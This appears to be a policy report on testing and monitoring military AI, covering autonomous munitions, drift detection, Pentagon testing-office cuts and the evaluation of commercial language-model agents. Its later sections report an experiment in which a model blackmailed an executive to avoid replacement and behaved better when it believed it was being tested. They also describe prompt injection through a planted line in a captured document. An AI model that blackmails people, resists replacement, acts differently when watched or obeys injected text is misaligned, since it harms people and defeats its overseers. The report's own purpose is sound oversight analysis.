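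**Runtime assurance** can limit a whole vehicle as well as a single model. On the loitering munition, a monitor could hand control to a simple autopilot at the edge of the square the operator marked, and the autopilot would turn the aircraft around. This can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the force wants the munition to leave the square on no more than 1 in 100,000 flights:

- Testing this directly at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flights without a failure.
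- If the main software tries to leave on no more than 1 in 100 flights, and the safeguard fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000.
- Testers can support the first of these rates with 299 flights and the second with 2,995 trials of the safeguard, in which they force the main software to head for the edge.

If each claim has 95% confidence, testers can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The calculation also requires the forced cases to resemble the real ones. An enemy who falsifies the munition's satellite navigation could mislead the main software and the monitor at once, making the safeguard fail far more often than in the trials.

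Runtime assurance works best for limits that a simple component can check, such as position, altitude and time. It is much less useful for stopping the system from attacking a bus, because a component that could reliably recognise buses would be about as complicated as the recogniser it is supposed to check.

**Cognitive instrumentation** means recording what an autonomous system detected, which options it evaluated and which it selected. If a munition breaks off its attack on a bus, the recording can show whether it recognised the bus or merely lost track of it. Only recognition is evidence that the munition can tell buses from tanks. The recording may contain the label "tank" and a confidence of 90%, but not why the model assigned that label. Recording also uses computing power, so testers have to check that the munition behaves the same way without it.

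**Task-based certification** approves a system one task at a time, much as an air force may clear a pilot to fly by day before clearing them to fly at night or refuel in the air. A force could certify the munition to patrol and return, but withhold certification for attacks until it has better evidence. However, tasks can affect each other. A munition that searches well and attacks well in separate trials may still attack the wrong vehicle if it has to switch between the two while the target is behind trees.

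### Why independent testers matter

Whoever plans a trial can make almost any system look good or bad by choosing the terrain, the crew and the enemy's behaviour. The developer wants to sell the system and the programme office wants to meet its schedule, so both have reason to prefer easy conditions, even if they act in good faith.

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after a series of weapon failures, including M16 rifles that jammed in combat, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is an advocacy group that opposes the recent cuts. POGO also says that Colonel James Burton of the air force struggled for years to get the army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley armoured vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in battle.

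The law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests of their weapons. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the test plans, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results. It can't block full production, which the Secretary of Defense may order despite a bad report. It has influence because the Secretary and Congress must receive its report before that decision.

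### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days and estimated the total savings at more than $300 million a year.

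The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists the authorised civilian positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
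| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports give different figures for the office's size before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, while Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian positions. By any of these figures, the office had recovered only part of its civilian staff by January 2026. Military Times reports that the reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

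The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts did not cause the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some of them in areas they didn't know well. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened. An undocumented shortfall would be worse than a documented one because a commander couldn't plan around it.

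Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". An October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. The Pentagon's stated reason for the cuts is speed. In November 2025, Hegseth said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", so that troops would get new weapons sooner.

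That trade can make sense if early use quickly reveals faults and someone records and corrects them, but it makes less sense if the people who would record them have gone. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" fast track, according to Military Times, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work.

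### The annual reports

In its latest annual report, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) treats AI mainly as something testers aren't yet equipped to evaluate. It calls for large investments so that test ranges can keep up with AI and other new technologies, and says that measuring how usable AI-heavy systems are for their operators is more important than ever. In the chapter on resources, it writes that testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E also plans to study which skills the Pentagon has lost through recent workforce reductions.

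The office also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data among them would save money and reveal faults earlier. But if the same people plan the development tests and judge the final results, the office would lose much of the independence Congress created it to provide.

By August 2026, the Pentagon had removed the testing office's public reports from its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security, reasoning that rivals can read the reports too. POGO found on 17 August that the annual reports were still on the site and only the links to them were gone, so the removal did little to keep them from a determined foreign reader. In a letter published by the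 Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the law requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report.

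## Watching a fielded system and deciding when to test again

After a weapon reaches the troops, engineers update its software, commanders find new uses for it and the enemy adapts. Each change can make the old test results less relevant. A force can handle planned changes with retest triggers, which require the weapon's owner to test or review it again. Noticing unplanned changes requires drift monitoring, which means watching a fielded system's inputs and outputs for departures from the tested conditions.

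### Retest triggers in Directive 3000.09

In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense ties different changes to different amounts of new work. The examples below use the invented loitering munition:

| Change | What has to follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones | New senior review before formal development, and again before fielding | A munition approved for use against tanks will now hunt boats |
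| Any change after the initial operational test | Tests to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded | Engineers retrain the recogniser |
| A new or revised operating state | Extra tests tailored to that state | The munition searches from a lower height |
| A changed state transition matrix | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system | The munition can attack without asking the operator |

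The directive does not say how to measure "substantially". A variant needs new senior review if it differs so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, so the need for review depends heavily on how precisely officials worded that approval. Approving the munition for "desert and open woodland, without snow" would clearly exclude a winter deployment, while approving it for "land warfare" would cover almost any use on land. Outsiders can learn little from past decisions, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

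Small changes can also add up, so the tenth update might differ greatly from the approved weapon even if each update differed only slightly from the one before. The directive uses the approved weapon as the baseline, so a programme office should compare each update with that weapon instead of the previous version.

A programme office can reduce the ambiguity by setting its own numbers in advance. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to define the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. It lists new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat as reasons to re-evaluate performance. For the munition, one criterion might be that more than 5% of flights are over terrain the testers never tried.

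### A small state transition matrix

The directive's glossary defines an operating state as a variable or vector "reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. The directive includes no example, but the simplest kind of matrix is a table of permitted moves. With only its "confirm" mode, the munition might have this one:

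| From | To search | To wait for operator | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wait for operator | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

The munition searches, sends a picture and waits. The operator can then order an attack, resume the search or send the munition home. The munition can't go straight from search to attack, so the operator has to order every attack.

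If engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of snow, the four states and the permitted moves stay the same, but testers still have to check that safety features, such as breaking off an attack, work as before. If engineers change the munition to search from 100 metres instead of 300, they have revised one state, and testers need to find out how the munition behaves in that state.

Now suppose engineers change "No" to "Yes" in the entry for moving from search to attack. This alters one of the 12 possible moves and might take one line of code, but it lets the munition attack without an operator's consent. A full operational test would be sensible, and the munition would also need senior review as an autonomous weapon. The size of a software change is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

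Adding a fifth state, such as landing on a roof to save power, raises the number of possible moves from 12 to 20. Any new state therefore changes the matrix and could require either a tailored test or a full one. The directive leaves that choice to the operational test office.

Engineers could also fill the matrix with probabilities, such as a 10% chance that a minute of searching leads to a wait for the operator. Retraining would then usually change the matrix, because the new recogniser would report more or fewer vehicles, so almost every update could require a full retest. A table of permitted moves is more workable, but it wouldn't change if the new recogniser made more mistakes within the same states.

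The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the munition changes state whenever it begins an attack. The requirement makes more sense for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because each round of learning produces an untested version.

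### Drift monitoring step by step

Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan and "timely detection of data drift", but no particular method. A common approach has five steps:

1. **Store a reference sample.** Testers keep pictures from the trials on which the approval rests, or measurements of those pictures such as brightness, contrast and the model's confidence.
2. **Compare each new window.** A window is a batch of recent inputs, such as the last 200 pictures. Software compares its measurements with those of the reference sample.
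3. **Raise an alarm.** If the difference exceeds a limit set beforehand, the software alerts the people responsible for the system.
4. **Obtain labels.** Analysts identify the vehicles in a random selection of the new pictures, including pictures in which the recogniser found nothing. Without those, they would never see the vehicles it missed.
5. **Restrict, revert or retrain.** The force limits how it uses the system, goes back to an earlier version or trains a new one.

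The right response depends on the cause. Reverting to the earlier version helps if the latest update introduced the fault, but not if snow caused it, because the earlier version wasn't trained on snow either. Limiting the munition to confirm mode may be the quickest safe response if operators can recognise the vehicles in the new conditions. Retraining takes longer and produces a model that needs its own tests.

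### A worked drift test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two samples of a measurement. For every possible brightness, software calculates what share of each sample is at or below that value. The result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of reference pictures with a brightness of at most x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the new window. Even two samples from the same source will differ a little by chance. For samples of n and m pictures, D exceeds the following limit in about 5% of such cases:

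1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 200 pictures in each sample, the square root is √(400 / 40,000) = 0.1, so the limit is about 0.136. Suppose 120 of the 200 reference pictures (60%) have a brightness of 50 or less on a scale of 100, but only 80 of the new ones (40%) do, because snow has brightened the ground. D is then at least 0.20, which is above the limit, so the software raises an alarm.

If the software tests four measurements five times a day, it makes 20 checks and, at a 5% error rate, raises about one false alarm daily. Crews may soon ignore the alarms. Testers can lower the error rate to 0.25% per check, which gives about one false alarm every 20 days. But this raises the limit to about 0.183, so the software will miss some real shifts that it would have caught at 5%.

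These error rates hold only if the pictures are independent. Two hundred neighbouring video frames from one flight may show the same field in the same light, so they can differ sharply from the reference sample even when the theatre hasn't changed. Testers should draw the pictures from many flights.

Large windows cause a different problem, because they can trigger alarms over harmless changes. With 2,000 pictures in each sample, a gap of about 0.043 is enough for an alarm, and a new camera setting could easily produce that gap without affecting the recogniser. An alarm is evidence that the inputs have changed, but establishing whether accuracy has changed too requires labelled pictures.

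### What the test misses

The most serious change that D misses is concept shift, as when an ally starts using the same T-72 tanks as the enemy. The pictures look the same, so D stays near zero however many the software compares, but some of the labels are now dangerously wrong. Liaison officers and intelligence analysts are more likely than any statistical monitor to detect this, so the list of retest triggers should include events such as an ally receiving new equipment.

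Comparing measurements can fail in other cases as well:

- **Rare objects.** If a new decoy appears in 5% of pictures and the rest haven't changed, it can widen the true gap by at most 0.05, far below the limit of 0.136.
- **New combinations.** Suppose half the reference pictures show snow by day and half show woodland by night. If the new ones show snow by night and woodland by day, separate checks of terrain and light find no change.
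- **Deliberate deception.** An enemy can paint a pattern that fools the recogniser but hardly affects brightness or contrast.

Monitoring the model's outputs can catch some of these. For instance, a sudden rise in the share of objects labelled "tank" may point to decoys. The model's confidence is a less dependable signal. The Air Force's missile recogniser was confident even when it was wrong, so a monitor that watched only for low confidence might have missed its errors.

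A force can also label a few randomly chosen pictures every week, even without an alarm. Twenty a week would reveal only large errors at first, but the sample would grow to 100 in five weeks. This can also catch concept shift if the analysts know which vehicles the ally now uses.

### Poor links and missing ground truth

A loitering munition is harder to monitor than a website, whose owner can record nearly every input. The munition destroys its own computer when it attacks, so if the enemy jams its radio, there may be no record left.

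Attacks with missing records are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 munitions each make one attack. Sixty keep their link and make 3 wrong attacks, while the 40 that lose it make 8. The surviving records show an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 11%. A monitoring team that ignores the lost flights would be measuring only the attacks made in easier conditions.

Munitions can send summaries when the link is too weak for pictures. A munition could count how many of its 200 pictures fall into each of 20 brightness bands and send only the 20 counts. This makes the drift test slightly less sensitive, because software can then check for gaps only at the edges of the bands. Reusable drones can store more data for collection after landing, unless their crews erase it, as the navy's P-8 crews did.

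Even a perfect recording doesn't establish what the munition hit. To judge the system, testers need the ground truth, meaning what the target actually was, but the evidence may be a burnt wreck behind enemy lines. Suppose a system is meant to strike tanks, and analysts can identify the target in 60 of 100 strikes, finding 57 tanks and 3 trucks. The error rate among identified targets is 5%, but the rate for all 100 strikes could be between 3% and 43%, depending on what the other 40 targets were.

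Reporting 5% would mean assuming that the unidentified targets were like the others. That is doubtful because a tank in an open field is easier to identify than one under trees, both for the munition before the strike and for analysts after it. A better method is to choose some strikes at random in advance and send a second drone to film each one. Twenty such films could be more informative than 60 cases that happened to be easy to check, though they would still leave out the tanks that the munition flew past.

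### Rapid reprogramming

The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is sensible in war, because an enemy who finds a pattern that hides tanks from the recogniser will keep using it until engineers respond. Maven's engineers showed in Ukraine that they could retrain algorithms overnight.

Unfortunately, retraining also restarts the count of failure-free trials. If engineers release a version every week and the trials take a month, the testers will never catch up. (A force that buys a commercial model can face the same problem when the supplier updates it.)

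Automated regression tests can help testers find cases that an update has made worse. Testers run the old and new versions on the same stored pictures and compare the results picture by picture, because an overall score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version labels 910 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the new one 930. The new version may have corrected 40 of the old errors but mislabeled 20 pictures that the old version got right. If those 20 are all trucks that the new version calls tanks, the update could make unintended attacks more common.

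Programmes can also design a weapon so that some of the test evidence remains valid after an update. In the earlier example of runtime assurance, a simple autopilot kept the munition inside a marked square, and 2,995 trials supported the claim that this safeguard rarely fails. Retraining the recogniser doesn't change the autopilot, so testers can reuse those results if the safeguard still operates in the same kinds of situation. They would have to repeat the 299 flights that measured how often the main software would steer the munition out of the square.

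Reverting to an earlier version, which Manual 5000.101 lists among the safeguards for fielded systems, has a similar advantage, because the force already has test results for the old version and knows some of its faults. The force needs to record which munition runs which version, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong attack came from the old software or the new.

### The September 2026 counter-drone memorandum

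A recent Pentagon policy shows how hard it can be to decide when old test results still apply. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the deployment of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The policy covers these systems whether or not they use AI.

The services may review a weapon's safety only once for each "system, configuration and use case", unless a material change brings new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or use case, or accepted a test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat, ExecutiveGov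 reports. They must also issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

Under the memo, delay counts as a risk too. Officials who refuse a request have to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If officials don't respond within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The reported corrections mainly change who handles legal reviews.

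There is a good case for this approach. Reports of drones over US military installations rose from 230 to about 420 in a year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). These are sightings, not attacks, and better reporting may explain some of the rise. But a base that waits months for approval is unprotected in the meantime. In January, the Pentagon's inspector general also called for urgent action in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

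Sharing results can improve the evidence. If five bases each run 299 failure-free trials of the same system, each can claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence. Together they have 1,495 trials, which support a claim of 99.8% at the same confidence. The task force will keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all the services, which makes pooling easier.

But pooling works only if the conditions are similar enough. Suppose a counter-drone system mistakes 1 in 1,000 birds for a drone. At a desert base with 10 birds a day, it would raise one false alarm every 100 days. At a coastal base with 2,000 gulls a day, it would raise two every day. The system and its configuration are the same at both bases, and an official could easily describe both uses as "defending a base against small drones". The gulls may therefore not be counted as a material change unless someone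 thinks to ask about them.

An earlier safety finding may also concern a different danger from the one now in question. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed some counter-drone systems and found no increased risk to the flying public, according to its administrator's statement, carried by Joint Base San Antonio. That finding covers the danger to aircraft but doesn't establish how well crews can tell gulls from drones.

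The memo offers some protection, because it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety and it leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* reports that an agreement between five federal departments, announced on 9 November, also gives the FAA a role in assessing the safety of proposed systems. But the FAA's concern is civilian airspace, and it would not necessarily check how the system performs against other threats at a new base.

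These checks matter more because Directive 3000.09's exemptions for defensive weapons free many autonomous counter-drone weapons from senior review. The directive's rules on monitoring and software changes still apply to these weapons. But an official under pressure to approve within 30 days could mistake an old safety review for proof that the system will work at the new base.

A reasonable compromise is to reuse earlier test results only for the conditions that match. The new base would list its terrain, weather, air traffic, birds and likely drones, compare the list with the earlier tests, and could then run a short trial for any conditions that differ. For the gulls, staff could record the system's detections for a few days with its weapons switched off. Meanwhile, crews could have interim approval to use the sensors, or to fire only after a person has identified the drone by eye.

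The same question could arise for other weapons when the Pentagon updates Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". If the new directive adopts the memo's approach to earlier results, it should also name someone to check that the old test conditions match the new ones, and give that person enough time.

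## Testing commercial language models and agents for military use

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of writing so that it can answer questions, summarise reports or write code. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a search engine or a mapping program, and can take a series of actions by itself. The Pentagon buys many of these models from companies that also sell them to the public. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to use AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Pentagon has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform.

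The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for both have matured. Many commercial language models are excluded on both grounds, because their developers also use reinforcement learning. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A model that summarises intelligence or suggests which building to strike may therefore fall outside both documents.

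Neither document appears to have changed. If the Pentagon followed the CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon, the directive would cover target suggestions but would still not cover intelligence summaries.

The gap in the testing rules is smaller for weapons. If a language model steers an armed drone, the directive's testing rules apply to the whole drone, though the manual's AI procedures include no instructions for examining the model. Those procedures could cover only part of software such as Maven. They would require the manual's four datasets for its vehicle recogniser, but not for a language model that turned the detections into a written target list. General rules on operational tests still apply to large programmes, but a staff officer with a GenAI.mil account can put a model to a new use without starting a programme.

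### Why the earlier methods are hard to apply

A hypothetical assistant for a brigade's intelligence staff might read the day's reports, search a database, write a summary and propose targets on a map.

Testers of the vehicle recogniser could list six factors with four levels each, which gave 4,096 combinations. No such list exists for the assistant, because its inputs are whatever the staff type and whatever the reports contain. Testers can vary the task, the language and the length of the reports, but the answer may also change if an officer asks "Could a T-72 cross here?" instead of "Which bridges can carry tanks?"

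Summaries are also harder to mark than answers about whether a picture contains a tank, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one report that mattered. Several officers should mark the same summaries separately. If they often disagree, a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant leaves out a warning about a nearby hospital in 5% of its answers. A tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. Asking 20 times gives a 64% chance of seeing the omission at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts, the same number as for the munition trials, and those attempts cover only one question about one target.

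The assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the standing instructions engineers give it (the system prompt), and the tools and databases they connect to it. Changing one line of the instructions or adding a database may change how the assistant behaves even though the model is the same, so testers have to approve the whole combination.

An enemy can also try to change a model's instructions through prompt injection, which means hiding a command in material the model will read. For example, a line in a captured document might tell the model to ignore reports about the eastern road. Courtney reports that in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security policy that addresses both prompt injection and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

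Agents add the problem of long sequences of steps. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents sometimes correct themselves, but an early mistake can also cause later ones, so testers have to run the complete task.

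Testers can't try every route an agent might take through a task. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences. It is more practical to judge the result and record whether the agent did anything forbidden on the way, such as sending a strike request without permission. Testers can do this safely in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer system that strike requests can't leave. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create sandbox environments for AI.

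Finally, the supplier may replace the model. The force controlled when the recogniser was retrained, but a company could change a commercial model overnight without changing the name on the screen. NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives testers a chance to retest each new version. However, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to run the tests before approving the change, and someone still has to decide which changes are "material".

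### Models that recognise a test

A calculation based on test results assumes that the system will behave the same way in use. The vehicle recogniser gives a picture the same label whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company or suspiciously tidy documents, and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

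In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 manage email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

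The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's stated belief caused the difference in behavior. The scenario was also contrived, and the model is no longer new. But the result is worrying for testers because the model behaved better when it wrote that it was in a test.

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 10% of real cases, but in only 1% of the cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure:

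0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

The real rate is more than three times as high. Testing in effect creates a distribution shift, so running more of the same tests would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number, as more desert pictures did for the recogniser.

They can reduce it by using real message traffic from past operations, including its misspellings, duplicates and irrelevant attachments. They can also run the agent beside a working staff and record its requests without carrying them out. Neither method is perfect, since an agent whose requests never take effect may end up working on different problems than it would in a real operation. Drift monitoring after fielding matters more here than for a recogniser, because it can catch behaviour that the tests suppressed.

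### What CDAO does instead

For generative AI, CDAO has published guidelines and a version of its responsible AI toolkit, which helps project teams identify risks and choose ways to reduce them. In 2024 it hired Scale AI, a data company, to help develop tests for language models, including question sets based on military work. These resources help teams that want to test their models well, but they do much less to make a hurried team test properly, because guidance does not bind a programme the way a manual does.

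In January 2025, CDAO announced the results of its best-known practical trial, a pilot in military medicine. The pilot used crowdsourced red-teaming, in which a large group of people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. The non-profit organisation Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency, which manages military hospitals.

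Using clinicians was a good choice because a doctor is more likely than a software engineer to notice that a summary has dropped a patient's allergy. A group of 200 people will also think of more ways to phrase a question than a small test team will. The same design could work for the invented assistant, with intelligence officers in place of doctors.

The 800 findings can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many answers the testers examined. They would mean a 10% rate if they came from 8,000 answers and a 1% rate if they came from 80,000. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and a "potential" vulnerability may turn out to be harmless. Even with that total, the rate would describe people who were trying to cause failures, and ordinary staff would ask different questions. Red-teaming is best at finding out what can go wrong, so testers need a second exercise,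 in which users do their normal work, to learn how often it does.

The Pentagon has few people to spread such methods. Its Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach staff about the department's AI guidelines, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. This comes from an October report by GAO, as described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which were not specifically language models:

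- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

The first figure is not necessarily bad news, since a team that has looked for risks should find some. The third is more troubling, though some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that doesn't plan for monitoring may not build in the recording it needs, and recording is harder to add later.

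The Pentagon avoids much of the problem for code written with AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat such code as unverified and give it the same kind of review and security testing as code written by hand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and developers must record which models and versions they used.

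This works because people can test the product before they rely on it, so they don't need to know how often the model makes mistakes. It would also work for some of the assistant's output, such as a quoted map reference, which an officer can check against the original report in seconds. But checking that a summary of 300 reports left out nothing important means reading all 300, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

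### The January 2026 strategy

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) directs CDAO to arrange with suppliers so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

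The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing. Hegseth, who signed it, writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The 30-day target has some merit because a new model is often better than its predecessor, and a force that takes six months to approve it is left using the worse model in the meantime. Courtney reports that the services routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks. If a supplier released a model every two months and approval took four, staff would receive each version just as its second successor came out. In the army, a model cleared for the office network also needs a separate assessment before troops can use it in the field.

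A serious test could fit into 30 days if testers prepare it before the model arrives. Suppose they collect 20 answers to each of 500 questions. If an officer marks an answer in three minutes, the 10,000 answers take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three officers. Having the questions, marking rules and officers ready whenever a new model arrives is harder. Trials with operators and an opposing force would take longer, so a model that proposes targets should get more testing time than one that drafts emails.

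The strategy's wording allows a targeting cell to keep the version it has tested until the new one passes. CDAO has to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days, but it doesn't have to replace the model in every system by then. But the strategy also states that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and a commander could reasonably take that as an order to switch.

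The monthly Barrier Removal Board, which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up, can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The same Under Secretary oversees developmental testing and is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development, so the office that is supposed to require tests also runs the board that can waive them.

What remains depends on where each requirement comes from:

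| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets and other AI test procedures | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently, though they don't apply to generative AI anyway |
| Senior review and weapons testing | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear: it is Pentagon policy, but has its own waiver process |
| Operational and live-fire tests of major systems | Title 10 of the US Code | No |
| Department-wide framework for assessing AI models | 2026 defence act | No |
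| Security policy for AI, including prompt injection | 2026 defence act | No |

The last two rows matter most for a language model that is not part of a weapon or a major programme. Congress can require the Pentagon to write the framework, but what the Pentagon writes will determine how demanding the tests are.

The strategy does order some new measurements. CDAO had to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to keep out models whose developers had tuned them ideologically. It must also track how quickly programmes deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Of these, only the effect on missions comes close to measuring whether the answers are right, and even that can mislead. Staff may use an assistant heavily because it saves them two hours a day, and not discover for months that it has been dropping reports.

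### NSPM-11's orders on testing

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard test methods. The Pentagon must work through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The methods must cover checking that a system meets its requirements ("conformity verification") and maintaining high-security AI systems after deployment.

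The order for the test range has an earlier deadline but is weaker, because the White House asked only for a plan that includes one. By 3 September, the president's science adviser and the budget director had to develop a roadmap for computing resources, which "should include the establishment of an AI test range for national security use cases". (Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the roadmap among the 120-day tasks, but the memorandum gives it 90 days.) Building the range depends on money from Congress.

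It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. The test methods go to two White House officials for review, at "appropriate classification levels", and will be published only "where appropriate", so the Pentagon could have delivered them on time without any of them becoming public.

The best arrangement is probably to publish the test methods, so that researchers can criticise them, but keep the questions secret. Developers collect training text from the internet, so published questions may end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score well because it had seen the answers. Testers withhold the independent test dataset from developers for the same reason.

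Standard methods would also help with Courtney's complaint that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the navy and the air force tested assistants the same way, each could use the other's results, at least for similar work.

The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and testers can measure it fairly directly. They could order an agent to stop at a different step of a task in each trial, then count how often it stops and record what it leaves unfinished. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is much harder to test because an agent can do the right thing in every trial without pursuing the objective its users had in mind.

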